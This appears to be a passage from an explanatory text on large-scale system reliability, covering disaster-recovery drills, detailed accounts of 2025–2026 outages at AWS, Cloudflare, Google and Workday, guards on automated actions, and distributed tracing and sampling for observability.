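Small-scale fault injection breaks one machine or service at a time, so it would miss the naming loop. Finding that kind of loop requires a rehearsal that takes down a whole site.

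Google has run a yearly exercise called DiRT, short for Disaster Recovery Testing, since 2006. Over several days, the organisers break live systems and keep some experts and managers from helping, to test whether enough other people know how to recover. The exercises have exposed gaps in office procedures as well as in software. During one exercise, staff needed fuel for a data centre's generators and did not know how to get such a large emergency purchase approved.

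Facebook set up a team called Project Storm in 2014 to simulate major outages (AIwire, 2016). Signs at headquarters told everyone about the coming drills, including the staff who restocked the kitchens, but in one early drill the team forgot to tell other offices, and the traffic problems surprised people there (SiliconANGLE, 2016).

When a data centre fails, its traffic has to go elsewhere, and the order in which services move matters. At the OSDI conference in 2018, Facebook engineers described Maelstrom, a system that manages this process. It stores the dependencies between services, moves traffic in an order that respects them, and checks that the receiving data centres remain healthy. The engineers tested it by moving all live traffic out of entire data centres and then back again. By 2018, Facebook had used Maelstrom in more than a hundred real data-centre outages over four years. That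 is a good record for the loss of one site, but Maelstrom needs a healthy data centre to receive the traffic, and none was available during Facebook's outage in October 2021.

Meta's newest drills cut power to an entire region with no preparation just before the test. A region is 50 to 60 times as large as the unit Meta normally expects to lose at once, and millions of services have to start together and find one another. Work on these drills exposed the risk of circular dependencies among Twine's own control-plane services, without which nothing else in the region can start. It also exposed a problem Meta calls a boomerang. When power fails, Twine signals services to shut down. Its own control plane also shut down in response to those signals, leaving other services running with nothing to stop them. Meta now lets the control plane ignore power-related shutdown signals.

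To limit the risk, Meta tested start-up dependencies in new regions before they went live and in "shadow" copies of live ones. It then cut the power to its newest and smallest live regions before moving on to large ones. It decided beforehand to accept brief errors and some failed racks of servers, but not lost data, permanent damage or lasting harm outside the region. Meta has published neither recovery times nor a count of the faults it found. The drills have mostly covered storage and databases so far, and regions serving live user traffic are next.

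### Workday, November 2026

A recovery test can also cause an outage. On 13 November 2026, a failure at Workday, which runs personnel software for other companies, locked out employees at some 11,500 businesses, according to *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts* (Phillips, 2026). *Workday outage disrupts thousands of businesses worldwide* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that customers such as Walmart and Target lost access to payroll, timekeeping and leave requests.

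Services at Workday's disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the production databases, which hold customers' live data, and left the data inconsistent, according to *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026). Hochstein pieced this account together from what Workday had told others and found no public report from the company itself. The claim that a backup test triggered the writes comes from press coverage, including *Workday-Ausfall sperrt Beschäftigte aus ihren HR-Konten* (Seyfferth, 2026), which relies on another outlet for it.

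If those reports are right, the production databases depended on the recovery site doing nothing, a dependency that few engineers would think to include in a diagram. A recovery site has to be able to write real data in a disaster but must not do so in a test. One safeguard is to give the active site a numbered permit and make the databases refuse any write with an older number. The permit system then also has to work in a real disaster.

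The damage is also harder to undo than in a drill that cuts power. Stored data should still be correct when Meta turns the power back on, but restarting the servers does not fix wrong writes, so engineers have to work out which records to trust. The tests are still worth running. During an earlier outage in August, Workday told customers in an alert reproduced in *Resolved* (2026) that it was preparing to switch to disaster recovery in case repairs failed. Switching thousands of companies to an untested site would have been very risky.

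### Google's London region, October 2026

Google's London region has three zones, and losing one should not take down the others (Heaton, 2026, *Which suppliers could you not work without for a day?*). A power failure tested this on 20 October 2026.

The failed zone's data centre normally has two mains feeds. Engineers had disconnected feed B for repairs after a generator test on 14 October found problems, so feed A carried the whole load. At 06:53 an underground cable fault cut feed A. The generators should have started while batteries carried the load, but the controllers measured feed B's voltage at a point before the open switch, so they detected a healthy supply that could not reach the building and never sent the start signal. They also blocked the staff's attempt to switch the supply remotely. The batteries ran out at 07:00 (Google Cloud, 2026).

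There were two controllers, but they ran identical logic and shared sensors. If two independent controllers each fail 1% of the time, both fail together once in 10,000 times, but a fault in shared logic stops both every time it occurs. Several redundant cooling systems had already failed together in Google's London region in July 2022, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022).

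Power returned to the data halls at 08:20, but most customers waited much longer. Storage devices that had stopped abruptly took hours to recover, and engineers held back other services to protect the data. By 13:08, 99.5% of virtual machines were working. Google has since made site staff practise the emergency power procedure twice a shift and is expanding its recovery tests for a complete loss of power.

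Customers with everything in the failed zone lost service, as Google's terms led them to expect. Those who had paid for several zones had mixed results. Bigtable, a database, switched to copies in other zones as intended, but AlloyDB, another database, started some switches up to 95 minutes late. Apigee X, which manages calls between companies' software, keeps three copies of its data and needs a majority of them. A scheduling mistake had put two in the failed zone, so the service returned errors for more than seven hours.

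Google says the healthy zones had trouble mainly because displaced work overwhelmed their spare capacity and some control-plane programs there still needed components in the dead zone. It calls these failures unexpected and says that it designs regional services to survive the loss of a zone. By that standard, the zones did not work as customers expected, though Google has not published the share of multi-zone customers who were affected. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Royal Mail, Revolut, HSBC and Lloyds among the affected businesses, but public reports do not show how each had spread its systems.

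During the outage, Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) advised customers to try moving their work to another zone or region, but warned in the same update that they might not yet be able to create new workloads. Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud*, recommends checking beforehand whether the remaining zones have enough room. A customer can reserve capacity for its own systems but cannot check how much the provider holds for everyone else who will need it at the same time. Google found no effects outside London, so a second region would have helped. But London is Google's only UK region, so a company that must keep its data in the country would need another provider or its own data centre.

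## Outages caused by automation and protective tools

Workday's recovery site and the generator controllers in Google's London data centre were both meant to keep a service running, and each played a part in an outage. Years earlier, Hochstein (2017) had proposed in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual intervention meant to fix something minor or unexpected behaviour by a subsystem whose main purpose is to improve reliability.

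Hochstein gave three AWS outages as examples. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers leaked memory. In 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service while following a protocol presumably meant for fault tolerance. The 2017 outage began while somebody was investigating why a billing system was slow. Hochstein later told InfoQ that one reason for this pattern is that making a system more reliable often makes it more complex.

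Three chosen examples can't show that the conjecture holds for "most" major incidents, and it is hard to test because protective tools are everywhere. If four in five of an operator's control-plane programs exist to improve reliability, then randomly distributed defects would occur in a protective program 80% of the time, even if protective software were no more dangerous than any other. A fair test would compare major incidents with minor ones in the same system, or protective software with other software that is as large and changes as often. If protective tools were involved equally often in both groups, the conjecture would be true but uninteresting. If most major incidents at very reliable operators came from ordinary product defects, it would be false. "A certain level of reliability" also needs a number, or a defender can dismiss any counterexample as coming from a system that was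 not reliable enough.

Even if the conjecture is true, the tools may be well worth having. For example, a service might have 100 major outages in a decade without protective tools. If the tools prevent 98 of those and cause four new ones, the service has six outages. Two-thirds of the six involve the tools, but removing the tools would raise the total to 100.

### A race between two writers

A race condition is a defect whose effect depends on the order in which programs act. Suppose programs A and B both update a shared record, and each checks that its version is newer than the current one before writing. The record holds version 4. A has version 5, checks that 5 is newer than 4, and is then delayed. Meanwhile, B checks and writes version 9. When A resumes, it overwrites version 9 with version 5, because its check passed before B wrote.

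If A is quick, nothing goes wrong, so engineers can run a test a million times without seeing the fault. They can fix it by making the check and the write a single step that no other program can interrupt.

### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

A race of this kind started a 14-hour disruption in AWS's Northern Virginia region. The disruption began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Customers reach DynamoDB through a DNS name that leads to hundreds of load balancers. The load balancers' capacity changes constantly, so software manages the DNS records.

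AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two kinds of program. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a plan, which lists them and gives each a share of the traffic. Three Enactors, in separate zones, copy the latest plan into Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Each Enactor can do the whole job alone, so updates continue if a zone fails. On the night of 19 October, events happened in this order:

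1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in place and began applying it to DynamoDB's endpoints, the names that customers connect to. It met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
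4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and every address disappeared from the endpoint's record.

This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Anyone who looked up DynamoDB received a valid reply that contained no addresses.

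Normally the next plan would soon have corrected the record. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained why it did not in a talk, available as an automatic transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. With every change, an Enactor also saved a pointer to the previously live plan so that operators could return to it. With the live plan gone, the pointer had nothing to refer to, and the code could not handle that, so every Enactor got stuck. According to the transcript, the delays occurred because the Enactors use a lock to take turns, and one of them failed to get it several times in a row, waiting after each attempt.

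Engineers therefore had to repair the record by hand. Hundreds of alarms were going off in the responsible team alone, and it took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of the repair tools did not work, because their designers had assumed that at least one Enactor would be running. Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, as stored copies of the empty answer expired.

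The first failure lasted less than three hours, but it also disrupted EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region at once. This took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, which made this a metastable failure. AWS had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected managers, which emptied their queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

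New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog in another program delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers began using some of these machines before the settings arrived. Health checks on healthy machines alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers repeatedly removed capacity and put it back. The extra work slowed the health-checking system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed whole zones from some load balancers. At 9:36 engineers switched off the failover, which restored all the healthy capacity and ended the connection errors.

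Hochstein (2025), in *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident*, counts five reliability mechanisms in the DNS failure alone: the duplicate Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. Each looks sensible by itself. The count is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it seems, because nearly everything in that part of DynamoDB exists for reliability, so almost any defect there would have involved a reliability mechanism. The health-check failover is stronger evidence, since switching it off ended the errors.

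After the outage, engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description that a computer can check against every possible order of events. They found that the original design was correct and that small later changes had introduced the race condition, so more careful design at the start would not have prevented it.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's proxy servers sit between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and passing on legitimate requests. One module uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The module reads a file of the traits, called features, that the model uses. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes because attackers keep changing tactics.

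Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions meant to make queries more secure and reliable. The query that built the file looked up a table's columns by table name, without specifying a database. Until that morning, it returned one set of columns. With the new permissions, it also returned columns from the underlying tables in a second database, which filled the file with duplicates.

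The proxies had reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the bad file exceeded that limit. Prince writes that they normally used about 60 features and that the file doubled in size. Doubling would give only about 120 features, so the published account seems to leave something out. The newer version of the proxy crashed because it had no code to handle the error. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots were likely to also block real visitors.

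The database servers were receiving the new permissions gradually. Every five minutes, the whole network received either a good file or a bad one, depending on which server ran the query, so it kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down by coincidence. Debugging tools made the outage worse by using processor time to attach extra information to each error. Engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24 UTC and had an old one in place worldwide by 14:30, three hours after the first errors.

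### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces the routes to them in blocks called prefixes. Cloudflare staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked, which was risky. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how an attempt to make this safer by automating it went wrong.

A new clean-up job regularly queried a server for the prefixes awaiting deletion. Its query contained the term "pending_delete" with no value. The server's code applied the filter only if the value was not empty, so it ignored the filter and returned every prefix. The job then began deleting them all. The query's author had included a limit, but in a form that the server did not recognise. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, at first took the error for the familiar mistake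 of forgetting to limit a query's scope.

The job ran for 50 minutes before an engineer identified it and shut it down. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the prefixes customers had brought. At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in under two and a half hours. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not a job that changes customers' data without a request from them, and their test data was not realistic enough to expose the fault.

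Stopping the job did not restore the prefixes. Cloudflare told customers they could announce them again from its dashboard, and many did. Laravel (2026), which runs a hosting service on Cloudflare's network, found the option locked and was offline for about three and a quarter hours. For about 300 prefixes, the job had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those settings to every machine at the network's edge. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, although their timeline shows an hour less between the first withdrawal and the last repair.

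The change was part of "Code Orange: Fail Small", a company-wide programme to make changes safer. The programme included a system for quickly restoring earlier settings, but it was not ready yet. Cloudflare has since reported completing the programme's safer way of changing configuration.

### Guards on automated actions

In all three outages, software acted on an assumption that had been true when an engineer wrote the code or when a program last checked it. AWS's Enactor relied on an old comparison of plans, Cloudflare's query on there being only one visible set of columns, and the clean-up job on a filter that the server had ignored. A person who wrongly believed the same thing might also have deleted a prefix. But a person would probably have stopped after the first few complaints, while the job went on deleting about 22 a minute. When software damages one item after another, the total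 is roughly:

items harmed = rate of action × time until somebody stops it

A rate limit reduces the first term. If the clean-up job had been able to withdraw only 20 prefixes an hour, it would have removed about 17 in 50 minutes instead of 1,100. But a customer who wants to remove 500 prefixes would have to wait 25 hours. Cloudflare planned a guard of this type to halt changes that are too fast or too broad, and AWS promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover. A rate limit would not have prevented the DynamoDB outage, because deleting a single plan was enough to cause it.

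Rate limits can also delay urgent changes, and DynamoDB sometimes has to move traffic out of a failing zone within minutes. Howard discussed giving urgent DNS changes a fast route and sending routine ones through a slow, careful one. Most DNS plans before the outage were routine, and the race condition would not have surfaced if there had been fewer of them. But engineers would seldom use the fast route, so they might find out in an emergency that it no longer worked.

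A sanity bound rejects values outside a plausible range. In November, Cloudflare's bound, a limit of 200 features, correctly detected the bad file. If the proxies had then rejected the file and kept using the previous one, customers would have had slightly outdated bot detection instead of an outage. Cloudflare now intends to check files it generates itself as strictly as it checks input from users.

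Rejecting empty values would have helped in two of the outages. The server could have returned an error when a filter had no value, and the DNS software could have refused to leave DynamoDB's main endpoint without an address. But the rule needs exceptions, so somebody has to specify which records must never be empty. For example, DynamoDB's older hostname has no IPv6 addresses, so an empty response to an IPv6 query for it is correct.

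An independent check tests an action just before it happens and does not rely on the same assumption as the program taking the action. AWS's Enactor made its check only once, at the start. Other checks fail because of their own defects, like the audit tool that let Facebook's backbone command through. Some cover only certain kinds of failure. AWS's customer support site could bypass an account system that did not respond, but during the October outage that system returned wrong responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Every such check is also another protective subsystem that can behave unexpectedly.

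The last resort is to stop the automation and leave everything as it is. AWS could do this with its DNS software, because existing records keep working without updates. Engineers knew that the race condition could occur in any region, but they did not finish switching the software off worldwide until nearly six hours after the outage began.

### What surveys say about causes

A few well-documented outages cannot show how common this pattern is. Surveys cover more incidents, but they have no separate category for protective software. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports survey findings from the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators. Of 96 operators, 45% blamed power for their latest significant data-centre outage. Of 403 respondents asked about IT service failures more broadly, 23% named networks as the most common cause and 21% named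 power. Software and configuration errors matter more in outages at outside suppliers, such as cloud companies. Of 59 respondents who had suffered a major outage of that kind, 54% included such errors when naming up to three main causes.

Of 220 respondents, 92% said human error contributed at least slightly to serious outages. Donnellan and colleagues do not count it as a root cause, because a bad update may reflect a software defect, a mistaken change or a failed test. The respondents are data-centre operators in general, they are judging their own organisations' failures, and several of the samples are small. The institute also collects media reports, 122 of them for 2025, but rates their accuracy as poor and acknowledges that they favour large, public-facing services. Its list of major outages puts both AWS's October failure and Cloudflare's November one under configuration errors, so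 even a perfect sample classified this way could not be used to test Hochstein's conjecture.

Operators' own reports give more direct evidence about hyperscale systems. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) classified a year of reports from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud by hand. Configuration errors were the leading cause overall, and led by a wide margin in outages that affected several regions. Single-region outages had more varied causes. This fits the three outages above, since a faulty setting can spread as far as the software that distributes it, while the fault in a broken machine stays local. But 46% of the outages had no stated cause, and the researchers left out AWS because Amazon gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

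Larger collections do not remove the bias. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems, but 429 come from one company, Atlassian, and none from AWS. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has broad and significant impact, so readers of such summaries see protective tools mostly when they have failed.

There is much less evidence about the incidents that automation prevents. The Uptime Institute keeps a confidential database of incidents, most of which never became outages, but excludes it from its analysis. In its surveys, the share of operators reporting a significant outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025, and Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) puts it below half. Donnellan and colleagues think automatic failover and rerouting may partly explain why more respondents now report no IT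 service outages, but better monitoring and equipment could also be responsible. Talluri and colleagues found that user-facing cloud services fail less often than the infrastructure beneath them. They consider fault tolerance the likely reason, but neither finding isolates the effect of automation.

AWS fixed the race condition and turned its DNS automation back on everywhere by 28 October. It would struggle to do without the automation permanently, because it has to keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date for a service like DynamoDB. But DynamoDB had run in every region for at least four days with the automation off, because AWS adds capacity weeks before it needs it. The Planner had therefore been producing new plans much faster than necessary.

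## Observability: metrics, logs and distributed traces

Operators who cannot predict how their systems will behave rely on telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself, to notice problems and find their source. Telemetry comes in three main kinds. A metric is a number recorded at regular intervals, such as requests per second. A log is a list of timestamped messages about individual events. A trace records the path of a single request through every service that handles it.

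### Two meanings of observability

In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs alone are enough to determine its internal state. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea around 1960. The state of a car moving at constant speed along a straight road, for example, consists of its position and speed. Two measurements of position are enough to calculate the speed, so the car is observable from its position. Measuring only its speed does not reveal its position, because the readings are the same wherever the car started.

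For linear systems there is an exact test. If the state x has n variables and changes according to x′ = Ax, and the outputs are y = Cx, the system is observable when the matrix made by stacking C, CA and so on has full rank:

rank [C; CA; …; CAⁿ⁻¹] = n

For the car, n is 2. The rank is 2 if the output is position and 1 if it is speed.

Nobody could write down A, the matrix that control theory uses to describe how a system's state changes, for Meta's thousands of services. Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, to mean that they can answer new questions about a running system without writing and releasing new code. How far they can do this depends on what the system already records.

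Monitoring means checking for problems that somebody has already thought of, for example with an alert that goes off when more than 1% of requests fail. The on-call engineer then needs observability to find out whether the failures all come from one phone model in one country. Operators need both, since an engineer has to learn that something is wrong before asking why.

A metric chosen in advance can mislead in conditions nobody foresaw. *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (Anand, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) compares traces of a test application before and during a network fault. The median response time fell from 314 to 54 milliseconds during the fault because many requests failed almost immediately. An alert for a rising median would have missed the fault, although the 99th-percentile response time rose from 659 to 1,043 milliseconds.

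### How tracing works

Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, gave what they believed was the first published account of a large tracing system in live use. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. When a request arrives, the front end gives it a trace ID, a random number that stays with it throughout. The front end also opens a span, a record of one piece of work with a name, a start time, an end time and its own ID.
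2. When the front end calls another service, it sends the trace ID and its span ID along with the call. Engineers call this passing the context.
3. The second service opens a span of its own, records the caller's span as the parent, and passes the context on in any calls it makes.
4. Each server writes its finished spans to a local file, and a collector picks them up.
5. The tracing system gathers all the spans with the same trace ID and uses the parent IDs to arrange them in a tree. The first span, which has no parent, is the root.

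If a service fails to pass the context, the tree omits the work downstream of it. Google largely avoided this because nearly all its programs called one another through the same shared library, so engineers could add tracing there once. Only 73 of several thousand applications needed some hand-written tracing code. Servers' clocks also disagree slightly. Dapper's tools allow for this by using the fact that a call must leave one server before it reaches the next.

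Suppose a shop's order page takes 300 milliseconds to load, and the trace contains these spans:

| Span | Parent | Start (ms) | End (ms) | Duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | none | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Account | Front end | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Recommendations | Front end | 60 | 180 | 120 |
| Orders | Front end | 60 | 270 | 210 |
| Database | Orders | 80 | 250 | 170 |

The front end waits for the account service, then calls recommendations and orders at the same time. After both respond, it spends the last 30 milliseconds assembling the page. The critical path is the chain of work that determines the total time. Here it runs through the front end, the account service, orders, the database, and back through orders to the front end.

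The recommendations service takes more than twice as long as the account service, but speeding it up would not make the page load faster, because the page also has to wait for the orders service, which is slower. Halving the account service's time would save 25 milliseconds, and halving the database's time would save 85. Reducing the database's time to zero would save only 90, because the page would then have to wait for recommendations.

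The trace does not show whether 170 milliseconds is unusual for this database. Anand and colleagues argue that diagnosis mostly means comparing a slow request with a fast one, or today's requests with last week's. Common tracing tools show one request at a time, so engineers have to find the differences themselves.

### From Dapper to OpenTelemetry

Dapper was useful to Google partly because engineers often misunderstood how its systems behaved. Sigelman and colleagues report that when web searches were slow, "even our best and most experienced engineers routinely guess wrong" about the cause. Traces exposed resource-intensive query patterns caused by unintended interactions between services, and many were easy to fix once found. The ad review team estimated that Dapper had helped it cut response times about a hundredfold. About 200 Google engineers used Dapper's main interface on a typical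 weekday.

Facebook's systems were more varied. Its earlier tracing tools each covered one part, such as browsers or back-end services, and changing the analysis took days. *Canopy* (Kaldor, Mace and colleagues, 2017) describes the replacement, which recorded 1.3 billion traces a day from phones, browsers and servers. Dapper's tree gives each span one parent, which does not suit work that waits in queues or depends on several earlier steps. Canopy instead records events and the links between them, and builds a more general graph from them.

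In March 2017, one Facebook page began taking 300 milliseconds longer to show its first content, an increase of about 13%. Engineers split the critical path into parts and found the extra time in the browser and in loading resources, such as the style files that control a page's appearance. Server and network time had hardly changed. Facebook predicts which resources a browser will need and sends them early, but its predictions for style files had become less accurate. The engineers then grouped the data by page section, each built by one product team, and found that the UserInput section had added 10 kilobytes of style files. A new feature had changed which files the section needed, and the prediction system did not account for the change. Engineers fixed the problem by reconfiguring the prediction system.

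The engineers could check which piece of the page was responsible without releasing new code, because Canopy already recorded that field, but they had to think to check it. Kaldor and colleagues say that successful diagnosis at Facebook usually began with human intuition, and they designed Canopy to let engineers test their guesses quickly.

Google and Facebook built these systems for themselves. Other companies mostly bought tools from suppliers, each with its own format, so changing supplier meant replacing the tracing code throughout their software. In 2019, two projects to create a shared standard merged to form OpenTelemetry, a free set of formats and libraries for telemetry. On 21 May 2026 it "graduated", reaching the highest maturity level at its parent organisation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). According to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's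 Graduation* (2026), OpenTelemetry has had more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies. Programmers and automated build systems downloaded its JavaScript package 1.36 billion times in a year, though one company can account for many downloads.

According to the OpenTelemetry project, traces, metrics and logs are ready for general use. Profiles, a fourth kind of telemetry that shows which parts of a program use the most processor time, are still in early testing. The project's developers are also working on conventions for recording what AI agents do. OpenTelemetry's graduation means that the project is stable, widely used and well run, but it is not evidence that companies using it repair their systems faster.

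### Sampling

Operators keep only a sample of traces, partly because tracing slows responses. Tracing every request in a Google web-search cluster made responses 16.3% slower on average, while tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. Storage is a bigger problem at today's volumes. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one e-commerce system at Alibaba produces around 20 petabytes of traces a day.

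In head sampling, the system decides at the start of a request whether to trace it, and passes the decision along with the context. This is cheap, because servers do almost no work for the other requests, but nobody knows at the start which requests will fail. If a share s of requests is traced and a share f has a fault, the expected number of faulty traces among N requests is:

N × s × f

If a service traces 1 in 1,000 requests and a fault affects 1 in 100,000, it records about one faulty trace per 100 million requests. At 1,000 requests a second, 100 million requests take almost 28 hours, and about 1,000 of them fail. Even after that many requests, there is a 37% chance that none of the failed ones was traced.

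Sigelman and colleagues argue that tracing only a small fraction of requests seldom matters for busy services, because any pattern worth noticing will occur thousands of times. That is reasonable for common causes of slowness, but less convincing for a rare fault that corrupts one customer's order or an outage that has just begun.

Tail sampling waits until a request has finished before deciding whether to keep its trace, so it can keep traces that were slow or contained errors. In the example, it could keep the traces of all 1,000 failures. But servers still have to create spans for every request, send them over the network and store them until the decision. The sampling rule can also miss a failure that is neither slow nor marked as an error, such as a request that quickly returns the wrong price.

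Alibaba used head and tail sampling together, but over 30 days an average of 27% of engineers' searches for traces found nothing because the system had discarded those traces. On 25 March 2024, for example, analysts wanted traces of particular requests from four days earlier, which nobody could have known would matter. Huang, Chen and colleagues' system, Mint, keeps the basic path of every request and full details only for a sample, which cut storage to 2.7% of the original volume. An engineer can always find out where a request went, but may not find the specific values that made it fail.

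Another approach is to discard parts of each trace. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) cites a study of Alibaba's data in which only about 10% of spans were critical for diagnosing performance problems. The paper's method uses the program's code and data from live runs to choose which spans to keep.

### Fields with many values

Suppose 0.1% of a service's requests normally fail, and the figure rises to 0.15%. The rise could be random variation or a small problem everywhere. If each record includes the build number (the exact software version), an engineer can group the failures by build and might find that one new build handles 1% of requests and fails 5% of them, while every other build is normal. Fields such as build number and customer number help engineers answer questions they didn't anticipate, because grouping by these fields can isolate a problem in a small group that barely changes the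 average.

Such fields multiply the amount of data in metrics, which usually need a separate series of numbers for every combination of values. A service with 50 kinds of request, 20 regions and 5 result codes needs up to 5,000 series. Adding 100 build numbers raises the maximum to 500,000, and adding a million customers instead raises it to 5 billion.

Adding a customer number to a trace takes only a few more bytes in a record that the server is already writing, but searching by that number quickly requires an index. Google found that an index for finding traces took up only 26% less space than the traces, so it kept a single index, by service, machine and time. As a result, the advertising team could not quickly search the notes it had added to its traces. Facebook instead calculated selected features from each trace as it arrived and stored them in datasets that could be searched quickly.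 The number of these datasets grew from 35 to 129 in 17 months.

Sampling also limits what the fields can show. With one request in 1,000 traced, a customer who makes 500 requests a day appears in about one trace every two days. Customer details make telemetry sensitive. To protect privacy, Dapper recorded which functions programs called but not the contents of the calls, unless developers chose to add them.

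### Incomplete traces and missing causes

Traces tend to be least complete when engineers most need them. In the network fault that Anand and colleagues examined, the front end timed out and closed its span before downstream services had finished. The resulting traces lacked whole sections, and the critical path calculated from a trace is very sensitive to such gaps. Huye and colleagues found that many traces at Meta and Alibaba are incomplete even on ordinary days. Telemetry can also fail along with the system it measures, as it did at Roblox.

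A complete trace shows where a request spent its time but often not why. Sigelman and colleagues give the example of a request that is slow because others are ahead of it in a queue. The trace shows a long wait at one server but nothing about the other requests. In a retry storm, a trace would correctly point to the database, but the engineer would also need the queue's length and the share of requests that were retries to see that the database was doing useless work. Programs can add queue lengths to their spans if someone has thought to write the code for it.

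Traces can also attribute work to the wrong request. A storage system may save several requests' data in a single operation for efficiency. Dapper attributed the whole operation to one of those requests, which then appeared to have caused far more work than it had.

### Gray failure

Operators' tools for replacing broken servers are generally designed for servers that either work or stop. In a gray failure, a server is partly broken and the system's checks do not detect it. Suppose a load balancer tests each server every few seconds by requesting a tiny page that the server keeps in memory. If a server's disk is failing, the server still passes the test, but every user whose data is on that disk gets an error. The load balancer keeps sending requests to that server. If it is set to choose the least busy server, it may send even more, because a server that fails requests immediately has few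 in progress.

In *Gray Failure*, a talk based on experience at Microsoft's Azure, Li and Huang (2024) argue that subtle faults tend to cause the major breakdowns in cloud systems. They call the key feature of these faults differential observability, meaning that a problem affects applications but the system's own failure detectors miss it. The abstract gives no figures for how common this is.

One remedy is to judge a server by how well it responds to the programs that call it. *Harnessing System Observability for Modeling and Detecting Gray Failures*, a talk announced by NC State, presents Panorama, a detector that uses what a large system can already observe about itself. The callers of the server with the failing disk, for instance, see its errors at once. But a caller may also report errors because its own network connection is bad, so the detector has to compare reports from several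 callers before it removes a server. Removing servers too readily is also dangerous, as AWS found in its October 2025 outage.

### Does tracing speed up diagnosis?

The best direct comparison of logs and traces is a small study, *Fault analysis and debugging of microservice systems* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2021). It reproduced 22 faults from industry in a test system for booking train tickets. Six graduate students tried to find and fix them with three sets of tools: plain logs, logs with search and charts, and those same log tools plus traces.

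Four of the faults were easy enough to fix with plain logs alone, and nobody solved two others with any tools. The remaining 16 took an average of 4.3 hours with plain logs, 3.0 hours with searchable logs and 2.3 hours with traces added. Traces were faster than searchable logs for eleven faults, equal for two and slightly slower for three. They helped most with faults in the interactions between services, which is encouraging because engineers at hyperscale operators find those faults hardest to predict.

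However, only one student tried each fault with each set of tools, so some of the differences may be due to the students rather than the tools. The test system had 41 microservices, according to FudanSELab's *The Replication Package of Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems*, while Meta has thousands. The students also had hours to work on each fault and no users waiting.

In *Revelio* (2021), 20 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers diagnosed faults in a small online shop, with 30 minutes for each fault. They had five hours of training and could use traces, network records and measurements of each machine. They found the correct cause 60% of the time. When a machine-learning tool also suggested what to search for, they found it 90% of the time, and successful diagnoses took about 14 minutes less. This suggests that people with plenty of telemetry often fail because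 they do not know what to search for. The experiment does not measure the value of tracing, because everyone had traces in both conditions.

The evidence from large companies is weaker. Google's hundredfold improvement is one team's own estimate, and it concerns making a service faster, not ending outages. Facebook's engineers chose their own examples. Anand and colleagues tested their tool mostly on faults that researchers had created deliberately, and did not measure whether it helped engineers. *Enjoy your observability*, an industrial survey, begins by noting that many companies have adopted tracing, but that it is unclear whether existing methods give them the observability they need. None of these studies compares the length of real outages with and without tracing.

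Google's experience suggests that traces help more in some emergencies than in others. Engineers could often use a few recent Dapper traces to find the bottleneck when a service was slow or timing out. But when a shared storage system was overloaded, they needed totals across all its users to see who was responsible. Those totals were useful only within ten minutes, and Dapper could not produce them that quickly in 2010.

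## Canary releases, staged rollouts and feature flags

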